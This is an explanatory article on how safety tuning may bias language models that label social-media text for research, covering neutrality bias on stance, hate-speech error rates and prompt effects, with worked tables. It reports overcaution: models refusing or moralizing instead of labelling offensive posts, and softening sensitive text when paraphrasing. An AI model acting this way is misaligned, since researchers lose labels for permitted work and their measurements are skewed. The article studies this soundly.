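# How safety tuning affects language models that label text for social science

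## How language models label text and what safety tuning changes

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning each text in a collection a category from a fixed list. For example, a political scientist might sort tweets about a law into "keep", "repeal" and "neutral", or a sociologist might mark comments as toxic or harmless. Researchers then use counts of these categories to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how hostile a debate has become. For a long time, the labels came from students following a written manual, paid crowd-workers, or classifiers, which are statistical programs smaller than language models that researchers trained on hand-labelled examples. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can label a text from written instructions without worked examples, which researchers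 call zero-shot labelling.

Companies train these models to be useful in conversation, avoid causing harm, decline certain requests and sound balanced on politics, not to serve as measuring instruments. Safety tuning is the part of this training meant to prevent harmful, offensive or one-sided output. Some researchers argue that it distorts the labels, so that a model trained not to take sides labels a partisan post as neutral, or a model trained to be cautious about slurs flags a joke between friends. Others think most of the error has more ordinary causes, such as vague categories, and that a safety-tuned model may be better at recognising harmful text.

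### One post, from codebook to published number

A tweet might read, "Platforms hide behind Section 230 while they delete whatever they like. Enough. Repeal it." Section 230 is the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) sorted real tweets about this law into keep, repeal and neutral. Its procedure is a good one to follow because the paper documents every step.

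Labelling starts with a codebook, a manual that defines the categories and settles borderline cases. For the related task of deciding whether a tweet is about content moderation, the codebook of Gilardi and colleagues counts a tweet as relevant if it discusses moderation, but not if it is itself an example of moderated content, such as a Donald Trump tweet that Twitter had marked "disputed". The codebook has to state this rule because neither a person nor a model would guess it from the word "relevant".

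The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt that contains the instructions, the tweet, and a request for a label. Gilardi and colleagues gave the model the same wording that their human annotators had received. They opened a new chat session for each tweet so that earlier labels could not influence later ones. They ran each tweet twice at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

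A language model returns a string of text, which may be the single word "repeal", a sentence explaining the choice, or a refusal, which declines the task and gives no label. A script has to turn that string into a category, usually by searching for the category names. If the reply is "The author does not want to keep the law, so: repeal.", a script that records the first category name it finds will choose "keep", the opposite of what the model wrote. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that a failed extraction yields a wrong label and no error message. If the script records every reply without a recognisable label as "neutral", refusals will inflate the count of neutral posts, even though the model never judged those posts to be neutral.

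The researcher then checks the model's labels against gold labels, the human labels treated as correct. Gilardi and colleagues trained three political science students to produce theirs, and computed accuracy only on texts where both annotators had chosen the same category. This common practice excludes the texts that careful readers found hard, which are also the ones where a slant in the model would most affect the labels.

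If the accuracy looks acceptable, the researcher runs the model over the whole collection, perhaps millions of posts, and publishes a result, such as the percentage of tweets favouring repeal each month or a regression estimate of whether Republican accounts favour repeal more often than Democratic ones. In either calculation, the invented tweet counts as one "repeal" label or, if the model mislabelled it, as one error.

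### Counting the mistakes

Accuracy alone does not show which kind of mistake a model makes more often. Suppose human annotators judged 20 of 100 posts harmful and the other 80 harmless, and a model labeled them as follows.

| | Model: harmful | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Gold label: harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The model's labels match the gold labels on 86 of the 100 posts, an accuracy of 86%. Its false benign rate (FBR), the share of truly harmful posts that it labels harmless, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Its false alarm rate (FAR), the share of truly harmless posts that it labels harmful, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of the collection that belongs to a category. The true prevalence of harmful posts is 20%, and it is 22% according to the model's labels. These figures are close because the two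 kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, but a researcher who used the labels to find the harmful posts would still miss almost a third of them.

Accuracy also flatters a model when one category is rare. A program that labelled all 100 posts harmless would score 80% and find nothing. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each category, the F1 score combines precision (how many of the posts given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the posts that deserve the label receive it):

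F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)

In the table, F1 is 28 / (28 + 8 + 6) = 0.67 for "harmful" and 144 / (144 + 6 + 8) = 0.91 for "harmless". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.79, so it gives the rare category as much weight as the common one. The program that calls everything harmless gets 0 for "harmful" and 0.89 for "harmless", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

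### What the early tests found

In the spring of 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, with crowd-workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using 6,183 tweets and news articles. The model was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd-workers' price. Its absolute accuracy was less striking, ranging from 59% to 83% across datasets on the two-way question of whether a text was relevant.

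The model was also very consistent. Two runs at the lower temperature gave the same label 97% of the time, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time and two crowd-workers 56%. This doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, because a model that wrongly calls a tweet neutral in both runs still agrees with itself. If safety tuning does shift labels, it would shift them the same way on every run, so the agreement rate wouldn't reveal it. Human mistakes are more scattered, so they lower the agreement rate.

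*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) was a much broader study, covering 13 models and 25 English-language benchmarks that ranged from stance and ideology to politeness and empathy. On most of the classification tasks, the models did worse than the best classifiers trained for the task, though they reached what the researchers called fair agreement with humans. Ziems and colleagues advised using a language model as one annotator on a human team. Progress since then has been uneven. On the same test items, the best 2026 model that Ibrahim and Zaki ran scored 92.5 out of 100 in macro-F1 on figurative language, compared with 17.5 for GPT-4. On stance, their best score was 75.8, compared with 76.0 for GPT-4.

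### From base model to product

A language model goes through several stages of training before a researcher uses it to label text, and each stage could in principle change the labels it gives. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence for social scientists in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*.

**Pre-training** produces the base model. Developers feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and adjust it to give the highest possible probability to each next token given the ones before. The resulting model continues text, so if it is given a codebook and a tweet, it may continue with a label such as "repeal" or with another tweet. A researcher can still get a label by comparing the probabilities of "keep", "repeal" and "neutral" as the next word. Those probabilities reflect the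 training text, including its prejudices, so a base model isn't neutral either. If a group's name often appears near insults in that text, the model may rate a harmless post that mentions the group as more hostile than it is.

**Instruction tuning** trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. This teaches it to follow prompts, which for labelling means applying the codebook and stopping after the label. The model can also pick up habits from whoever wrote the responses, such as readily using a middle category when a text is unclear.

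The same data includes **refusal examples**, which pair an unsafe or offensive instruction with a polite refusal. Lyman and colleagues note that these examples can lead a model to refuse instructions or moralize. A labelling prompt that contains a racist post looks a good deal like an offensive request, so the model may return no label, or a lecture that the script cannot parse. The missing labels would mainly be for the most offensive posts, so a study that drops unlabelled posts will undercount hate.

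**Preference training** usually follows. The model writes several replies to a query and an evaluator, usually human, picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a scoring function, called the reward, and then adjust the model to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal straight from the comparisons, without a separate scoring function. In the standard formulation, the ideal result of either method has a simple form:

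new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Preference training, in other words, reweights replies that the model could already give. Suppose the evaluators liked cautious answers, and that this taste carries over to labelling and doubles the weight of "neutral". On an ambiguous tweet where the old probabilities were 0.50 for repeal, 0.35 for neutral and 0.15 for keep, the new ones are 0.37, 0.52 and 0.11, and the most likely label flips to neutral. On a blunt tweet that started at 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, neutral rises only to 0.08 and the label stands. The numbers are invented, but the pattern gives something to look for. If preference training pushes labels toward neutral, the damage should gather on ambiguous posts, the same ones that drop out when researchers check accuracy only where annotators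 agreed.

Safety measures can also be added outside the trained model, through a system prompt or a moderation filter. A **system prompt** is text that the model receives before the user's message. The company writes the system prompt for its own chat website, and researchers can write one when they use the API, the programming interface for sending texts in bulk. A **moderation filter** is separate software that inspects requests or replies and can block them. Blocking removes some labels and leaves the rest unchanged. All of these safety measures, whether trained into the model or added outside it, are called guardrails.

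How much of this a researcher can inspect or remove depends mostly on whether the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Layer | Model behind a company's API | Downloaded model on the researcher's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, refusal examples, preference training | Built in; usually no base model to compare with | Built in, but the researcher can run the base model alongside if the developer released it |
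| Company's system message | Possibly present without the researcher's knowledge | Absent |
| Moderation filter | Under the company's control | Absent unless the researcher installs one |
| Written-out reasoning before the answer | Often hidden or summarised | Visible |

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the rulebook for its models' behaviour, supports the entries on hidden messages and hidden reasoning. It tells API customers that OpenAI may insert system messages they do not know about, and that they may not receive the model's chain of thought. Researchers also cannot easily see a label's probability change from 0.50 to 0.37, since none of the 19 model APIs that Ibrahim and Zaki tried returned usable token probabilities. They see only the final label, "neutral".

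### Safety tuning is a purpose, not a stage

Labeling the same posts with a base model and its aligned version, meaning the same model after all this further training, doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the aligned version has also learned to follow instructions. Suppose the base model gets 60% of labels right and the aligned version gets 75%. Instruction tuning may have added 20 points and safety tuning removed 5, or instruction tuning may have added 10 points and safety tuning another 5. The two scores alone can't show whether safety tuning made the labels better or worse.

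Safety tuning is hard to separate from training in instruction-following. Developers mix refusal examples into the instruction data, and the evaluators in preference training reward clarity, usefulness and caution in a single judgement. As a result, no intermediate checkpoint has all of the instruction-following and none of the safety tuning. To isolate safety tuning, a developer would have to train two models from one base on the same data, leaving the refusals and the safety-related preferences out of one. Most comparisons that social scientists can run change instruction-following and safety tuning together. The outer layers, such as the system prompt, are easier to isolate, since anyone can send the same posts to the same model with and without a neutrality instruction.

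### What the laboratories train for

Model developers have been fairly open about their aims for political neutrality. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 makes an "objective point of view" the default. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On contested topics, it should describe the significant views, giving each space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Application developers and users can override this default. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

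A less famous rule in the same document matters more for annotation. OpenAI wants its models to comply when users ask them to analyse or transform text they have supplied, even if the text would otherwise be off limits. The rule lists classification as a permitted task, and content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. So a model that refuses to label a hateful tweet has usually made a mistake by OpenAI's own standard, although OpenAI reserves the right to block requests at the system level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document in August 2026, mainly the guidance on teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

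Models also do not always follow their developers' published rules, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' rules and found that GPT-4.1 averaged 79% adherence to OpenAI's rules, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains for balance directly. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "character training", reinforcement learning that rewards replies matching a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), the current statement of how the model should behave, asks for neutral terminology and balanced information by default, but lets operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) turn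 off the balanced perspectives. API users need not follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness, but they can only instruct the model differently. The character training stays in the weights, and an instruction may not fully undo it.

Both companies test for the result. Anthropic gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides of the same topic, such as essays for and against a policy, and checks whether the two replies show equal effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 95%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for xAI's Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published these figures while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores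 of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with each phrased in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The test penalises replies that present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, amplify the user's slant, dismiss the user's view or refuse without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and refusals were rare.

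In both tests, the grader is a language model applying a written rubric, so these results also come from machine annotation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same even-handedness verdict 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Like the agreement between repeated runs in Gilardi and colleagues' study, this measures how consistent the verdicts are, not whether they are right.

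The larger gap for annotation is that the tests grade essays, stories and answers to questions, where the danger is that the model expresses a view of its own. An annotator has to report someone else's view, and a model can label the invented tweet "repeal" without taking a position on Section 230. A model could keep the two tasks separate, but its trained reluctance to take sides could also affect how it reads people who do take sides. A test of equal treatment could easily miss this, because a model that labeled every liberal post and every conservative post neutral would be treating both sides alike.

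## The case that safety tuning pushes stance and sentiment labels toward neutral

The main argument is that a model trained to answer "there are many views on this" when asked for its own opinion may also be too quick to answer "none" when asked to label the stance of a text. People similarly under-report opinions that others might disapprove of, which survey researchers call social-desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, applies the term to language models that give the more acceptable label instead of the one that best fits the text. On political topics the more acceptable label is often the middle one, which leads to neutrality bias, where the model labels texts that take a side as neutral more often than the gold labels do.

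A bias toward neutral would do more damage than random errors. When a model sometimes confuses "for" and "against" at random, many of the mistakes offset each other in a large collection. But if it keeps moving partisan posts into the middle, the public looks more moderate than it is, however many posts the researcher adds. Comparing two models wouldn't expose the problem if both had similar training, and a better prompt might not remove it.

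If the argument is right, models should use the neutral label more than careful human readers do. Heavily safety-tuned models should use it more than lightly tuned ones, and a prompt that stresses safety should increase its use further. Two studies are directly relevant to these predictions, one using Chinese posts about the war in Ukraine and the other using English tweets about abortion. Neither included a base model, which would have allowed the most direct test.

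### Weibo posts about the war in Ukraine

The phrase "bias toward neutrality" comes from Rogers and Zhang's *The Russia–Ukraine War in Chinese Social Media* (2024). They collected over 14,000 posts from February 2022 to July 2023 by searching Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, for pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and general keywords about the war. They prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a "narratologist", summarise each narrative in English in at most 20 words, and label its stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. They explained some slang, such as a nickname for Ukrainian soldiers that combines "Ukraine" and "Nazi". They described neutral posts as those that give factual updates and report battlefield developments without assigning blame.

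GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral. Rogers and Zhang reviewed the output with subject experts, using diagrams that grouped the posts by narrative and coloured them by stance, and changed the labels they thought were wrong. Most changes were from neutral to pro-Russian, and the corrected data was mostly pro-Russian. The original labels would have supported the finding that Weibo was fairly neutral about the war, which is also the Chinese government's official position. After the corrections, the data instead supported the finding that Chinese state media and influencers were spreading Russian propaganda on a large scale.

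Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, then asked whether guardrails were responsible. They gave the same posts and prompt to four models that anyone can download, Llama-2 from the US, Mistral from France, Qwen-1.5 from China and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. They picked these because Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, had already compared the models' guardrails. Leidinger and Rogers had given each model sentence openings that invite stereotypes about 171 social groups, such as "Why are older women", and counted how often it refused to continue. They counted refusals first by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and then with a separate classifier.

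| Model | Refusals found by phrase search | Refusals found by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (13B) | 71.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-1.5 (14B) | 40.4% | 32.3% |
| Falcon (7B) | 0% | 29.4% |

All four models labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral. Llama-2 used the label most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as in the table. But Rogers and Zhang found only small differences between the models, much smaller than the differences in refusals. They call the agreement among the four models remarkable, though the models' labels differed from the experts' labels.

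The agreement among the models is itself a danger, because researchers who can't afford expert coders may treat agreement among several models as a substitute. If the experts were right, doing that here would have led them to the wrong conclusion about Weibo.

### Does the bias follow the guardrails?

The matching order is weak evidence that guardrails matter. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The bigger problem is that the models differ in many other ways. Llama-2 and Qwen are about twice the size of Mistral and Falcon. The four models were also trained on different text, presumably with different amounts of Chinese. A model that doesn't recognise Weibo slang might well label a post "neutral" for that reason rather than because of its safety training.

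The size of the effect also suggests that guardrails are not the main cause. Refusal rates measured by the phrase search range from 72% to zero. If guardrails produced most of the neutral labels, Falcon's labels should have been close to the experts', but Falcon also labelled most posts neutral. Something that all four models had in common probably caused most of the neutral labels.

The guardrail explanation can still fairly be defended on two grounds. The phrase search undercounts Falcon's refusals, which the classifier found in 29% of its replies. Also, declining to finish an insult about older women differs from declining to call a post pro-Russian, so refusal rates may be a poor measure of caution in labelling.

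Rogers and Zhang print five example posts for all the models. GPT-3.5 had labelled all five neutral, and the experts changed each label to pro-Russian.

| Post, in brief | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian forces capture a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | neutral | pro-Russian | pro-Russian | pro-Ukraine |
| A British man leaves his family for a Ukrainian refugee and it ends badly | neutral | pro-Ukraine | neutral | pro-Ukraine |
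| Sanctions don't work and hurt civilians | pro-Russian | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Russians trust Putin | pro-Russian | pro-Russian | pro-Russian | pro-Russian |
| Hungary refuses to back sanctions on Russian nuclear energy | neutral | pro-Russian | neutral | neutral |

Falcon labels fewer of these five posts neutral than Llama-2 does, but it agrees with the experts on one post, compared with two for Llama-2. Two of Falcon's labels are on the wrong side. Five posts picked as illustrations can't establish a rate, but they show that a model can look less biased toward neutral simply by guessing more.

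The prompt could also account for some of the neutral labels. A post reporting that Hungary won't support sanctions is a factual update that assigns no blame, so it fits the definition of "neutral" that Rogers and Zhang gave the models. The experts presumably read it as pro-Russian because they knew the purpose such stories served on Weibo. The experts also started from GPT-3.5's labels and corrected them, which may have anchored them to the model's answers. Or, if they checked the neutral labels most carefully, it may have exaggerated the gap between their labels and the model's.

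The request for a summary is another possible cause, because the model wrote its own version of the post before choosing a stance. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Taboo for You?* that GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, softens sensitive text when it paraphrases, even if nobody asks it to. One of the Weibo examples seems to show the same effect. GPT-3.5 summarised the post about Putin as a discussion of Russians' trust in him and the impact of the Wagner incident, a 2023 mutiny by Russian mercenaries, and labelled it neutral. The summaries by Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon kept the claim that Russia had come out stronger, and those models labelled the post pro-Russian, though so did Qwen, whose summary was blander. If this is what happened, safety tuning may have affected the labels through the summary, and researchers could avoid much of the harm by asking for the stance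 alone.

Results from another set of models fit the guardrail ranking better, though not completely. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, gave five models political posts whose gold labels were all "favor" or "against", and told them to answer with one of those two words. Llama-3 gave some other reply for 61% of tweets about US politicians in one dataset, 64% in another, and 37% of posts from a debating website. The researchers counted such replies as neutral. Falcon's rates were 13%, 20% and 6%, respectively. Mistral's rate was between the two on two of the datasets and slightly above Llama-3's on the other, at 66%.

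GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI had trained it for safety, and the same model family labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral, yet it gave a reply other than "favor" or "against" in less than 0.2% of cases on every dataset. The obvious difference is that Rogers and Zhang offered a neutral label and Dubreuil and colleagues didn't. So GPT-3.5 could identify which side an author was on, and its neutral labels on Weibo reflect at most a tendency to choose the middle category when one is available.

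### Abortion tweets under four prompts

Kotte used English text and reported much clearer numbers. The study tested three 7-billion-parameter models (Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct) on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. The tasks cover hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte used four prompts per task, which gives 72 combinations of model, task and prompt. The models ran at temperature 0, so the labels don't depend on chance. Kotte ran downloaded copies, so no company filter or hidden system message could have affected the labels.

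The plain prompt, which Kotte calls neutral, tells the model that it is labelling social-media text for a research dataset. The safety-framed prompt describes the model as a responsible assistant "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and adds that someone is evaluating its alignment with human values. The depersonalised prompt calls the model a deterministic text-classification function. The chain-of-thought prompt lets the model reason briefly before answering.

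The abortion test set has 280 tweets. The gold labels are 67.5% against, 16.4% in favour and 16.1% "none". The table gives the share that each model labelled "against" under each prompt.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety-framed | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Depersonalised | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

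Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled 78 tweets as opposing abortion, compared with 189 in the gold labels. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 123. Every count in the table is below the gold figure, and Kotte reports that the missing tweets shifted toward "none". A researcher relying on any of these models except Mistral with chain of thought would have reported that fewer than half of the tweets opposed abortion, when about two thirds did.

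Mistral's macro-F1 on this task is 0.65 and Qwen's is 0.55, so Qwen made more mistakes on individual tweets even though the two models' overall percentages match. Zephyr's macro-F1 is 0.47.

The prompt comparison is the only true experiment in either study, because it changes the prompt and keeps the model and the tweets the same. With Mistral, the safety-framed prompt took another 19 tweets out of "against", as the guardrail argument predicts. But the depersonalised prompt took out 16, even though it contains nothing about safety and was meant to make the model behave less like a cautious assistant. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to the safety wording, and Mistral may just be sensitive to any change of wording. The safety-framed prompt lowered Zephyr's count of "against" labels by 8 and raised Qwen's by 6, but differences that small on 280 tweets don't mean much.

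Leidinger and Rogers saw the same unevenness in their stereotype test, where adding a safety system prompt did not reliably make models more cautious. Measured by the phrase search, refusals rose from 72% to 99% for Llama-2 but fell from 62% to 45% for Mistral and from 40% to 27% for Qwen.

None of the prompts fixed the abortion labels. Chain of thought helped Mistral most, adding 28 tweets to "against", but it made Qwen worse and barely changed Zephyr. Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets that oppose abortion ranges from 37% to 54% depending on the prompt, and a researcher could defend any of the four as reasonable. Kotte advises reporting the model and prompt together as one measuring instrument, and trying different prompts to see how fragile a result is rather than to fix it.

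### The opposite errors on hate speech

If safety tuning simply made models reluctant to use strong labels, the three models should also have under-used "hate speech" and "offensive". They didn't do so consistently. These are the error rates under the plain prompt:

| Model | Hate speech: FBR | Hate speech: FAR | Offensive language: FBR | Offensive language: FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
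| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Mistral applied that label to 75% of all the tweets and Qwen to 71%, compared with 43% in the gold labels. Zephyr's estimate matched the gold labels at 43%, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. Zephyr also missed almost three quarters of the tweets containing offensive language.

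Kotte sorts these results into three types. "Leniency bias" is under-flagging, with a high FBR and a low FAR. "Overcorrection" is over-flagging, with a low FBR and a high FAR. Neutrality bias is assigning too few strong stances and too many neutral labels. These types are useful for describing errors, but they apply to a model on a particular task, not to the model as a whole. Kotte presents Mistral and Qwen as the models that overcorrect, but on offensive language, the share of offensive tweets that each missed was larger than the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged.

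The mixed results also make the safety explanation harder to test. Safety tuning could plausibly have made Zephyr avoid ugly labels and made Mistral and Qwen oversensitive to ugly content. But an explanation that fits errors in either direction doesn't predict much unless researchers also specify in advance which training produces which error. Kotte says that the study doesn't isolate the cause, since the three models differ in their base models, data and training methods.

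### How much safety training Zephyr had

Zephyr shows the largest neutrality bias of the three, so its training matters to the argument. Kotte accurately describes it as heavily preference-optimised, but the preferences weren't about safety. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe building it from the Mistral 7B base model in two steps. They first trained it on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, using 64,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had scored four replies each on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following.

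Tunstall and colleagues state that their work does not consider safety. They also filtered the conversations to remove evasive stock phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences". According to Zephyr's page on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, the preference training did not align it to human preferences for safety, so it can produce problematic outputs.

In the stereotype test, the phrase search found that Zephyr refused 18% of the prompts, compared with 62% for Mistral and 40% for Qwen, though Leidinger and Rogers used earlier versions of Mistral and Qwen than Kotte did. If guardrails caused the neutrality bias, Zephyr should have had the smallest bias, but it had the largest. The comparison with Mistral-Instruct is the most informative because both models descend from Mistral's 7B base models and differ mainly in their later training. Zephyr, which had lighter safety training,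 found 45 fewer of the tweets opposing abortion than Mistral-Instruct did.

Zephyr doesn't rule out the guardrail account, because it learned from safety-tuned teachers. GPT-3.5 wrote its conversations and GPT-4 judged its replies, and a student model can pick up a teacher's caution without anyone intending it. The 18% refusal rate suggests that Zephyr picked up some, but nobody has measured how much. This version of the argument is also weaker than the original. The proposed cause is now chat training in general, including training for helpfulness, and the argument no longer implies that a developer who reduced safety tuning would get better labels.

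Zephyr's problem was specific to the abortion task rather than a general weakness at interpreting text. It had the best irony score of the three models, 0.80 compared with 0.62 for Mistral. Detecting irony also requires working out what an author means but doesn't say.

### What a "none" label means

The difficulty of the task itself is the most likely explanation for the neutral labels. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) collected abortion tweets that ended in hashtags such as #prayToEndAbortion, then deleted those hashtags to make the stance harder to detect. At least eight people judged each tweet. The paper reports that 67% of the tweets in the abortion set don't contain "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice". One of them reads, "The woman has a voice. Who speaks for the baby? I'm just askin."

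SemEval, the research competition that released the data, instructed its human annotators to use "against" for indirect opposition too, such as supporting someone who opposes the target or echoing another person's view. The label "none" was for everything else. Mohammad and colleagues originally offered separate options for neutral authors and for tweets that gave no clue to the author's stance, but they merged the two because annotators chose the neutral option for fewer than 1% of tweets. A gold label of "none" therefore almost always means that the reader couldn't tell the author's stance, rather than that the author was neutral.

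Kotte's prompt left all of this out. It asked for the tweet author's stance toward abortion as against, favor or none, and gave no rule about indirect evidence. A model that took the instruction literally, and labelled only what the tweet says, would answer "none" for many tweets that the annotators had labelled "against". If two thirds of the 189 opposing tweets in the test set never mention abortion, that is about 127 tweets, which would be enough to cover each model's shortfall in "against" labels (111 for Zephyr and 66 each for Mistral and Qwen).

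Older software had trouble with the same kind of tweet. Mohammad and colleagues trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters, with no safety tuning. Across the five topics in their data, it scored 75 out of 100 when the tweet expressed an opinion about the topic itself, and 43 when the opinion was about something else and the reader had to infer the stance on the topic.

This doesn't rule out caution. A current model can surely tell from "Who speaks for the baby?" what its writer thinks about abortion, and so could most models from 2023. If a model answers "none" anyway, it may be because its training discourages guessing people's politics from hints. That would be an effect of alignment, but a different one from reluctance to use the word "against", and telling the model in the prompt to infer unstated views might largely fix it. Mistral did better when it could reason first,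 which fits this explanation, but Qwen did worse, which doesn't.

Researchers could easily separate these explanations. They could add the SemEval rule to the prompt and see whether the model gives fewer "none" labels. They could also compare tweets that mention abortion with tweets that don't. If the model only fails to infer stance, it should do well on the explicit tweets, but if it avoids taking a position, it should underuse "against" even when the opposition is stated outright. Kotte did not analyse the errors tweet by tweet and leaves this to future work. The study also doesn't report how many replies were refusals, some of which could have been counted as "none" because it is an ordinary English word as well as a label.

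The middle category is just as ambiguous in other studies. For example, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorts documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and counts a text as neutral if it isn't political. A high neutral count under that definition isn't evidence of caution. Before researchers conclude that a model has a neutrality bias, they need to check that the model and the human annotators were given the same definition of "neutral".

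### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment labels record whether a text's tone is positive, negative or neutral, while stance labels record whether its author is for or against something. People can oppose abortion in warm, prayerful language. Mohammad and colleagues calculated how well a program could identify stance if it were given only each tweet's true sentiment. On abortion it would score 41.3 out of 100, barely better than the 40.3 it would get by giving every tweet the most common label. Stance labels could therefore be biased even if sentiment labels are not, so the claim about sentiment needs its own evidence.

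There is less evidence on sentiment, and it is mixed. Kotte's models had macro-F1 scores of 0.60 (Zephyr), 0.67 (Mistral) and 0.70 (Qwen) on sentiment. All three did better on emotion, at about 0.75, even though that task has four categories instead of three. The emotion task has no neutral option, so this result would fit with the neutral category causing errors. But anger and joy may be easier to recognise, and macro-F1 doesn't show whether the models chose neutral too often or too rarely.

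*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models use "neutral" more or less often than people do. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments that several people had each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral", and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 used "neutral" 12 to 14 percentage points less often than the human annotators. They over-used negative labels instead, especially disapproval, by 16 to 27 points. Only Qwen3, a small open model, over-used "neutral", by 16 points.

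This counts against the claim that safety tuning pushes sentiment labels toward neutral in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models for safety and balance, yet their models labeled these comments as disapproving more often than people did. It counts less against the narrower claim about politics, because most Reddit comments don't raise the contested questions on which companies train their models to stay neutral.

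On political news, however, *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. It compares human and model labels to measure how strongly an article's sentiment is associated with its perceived ideology. On strongly partisan topics, the models' labels showed a relationship in the same direction as the human labels, but models without task-specific training consistently overstated its size. Labels pushed toward neutral would more naturally have made the relationship look weaker. Training the models on human labels brought their estimates closer to the human ones. In one group of articles with a weak partisan signal, the labels from models without this training showed a relationship that the human labels didn't. The study suggests that these models were reacting to surface cues associated with elections.

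### The newest models

Nearly all the evidence for neutrality bias comes from small or old models. GPT-3.5 and the four Weibo models date from 2022 to 2024, and Kotte's models have 7 billion parameters each. Kotte points out that larger models may follow the codebook better, or their more intensive alignment training may give them stronger biases.

The best recent scores come from Ibrahim and Zaki, who tested 19 current models in September 2026. On stance, macro-F1 ranged from 56 to 76, and stronger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.5, while the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.5. The extra capability did help on implicit hate speech, where Opus scored 59.7 and Haiku scored 32.5.

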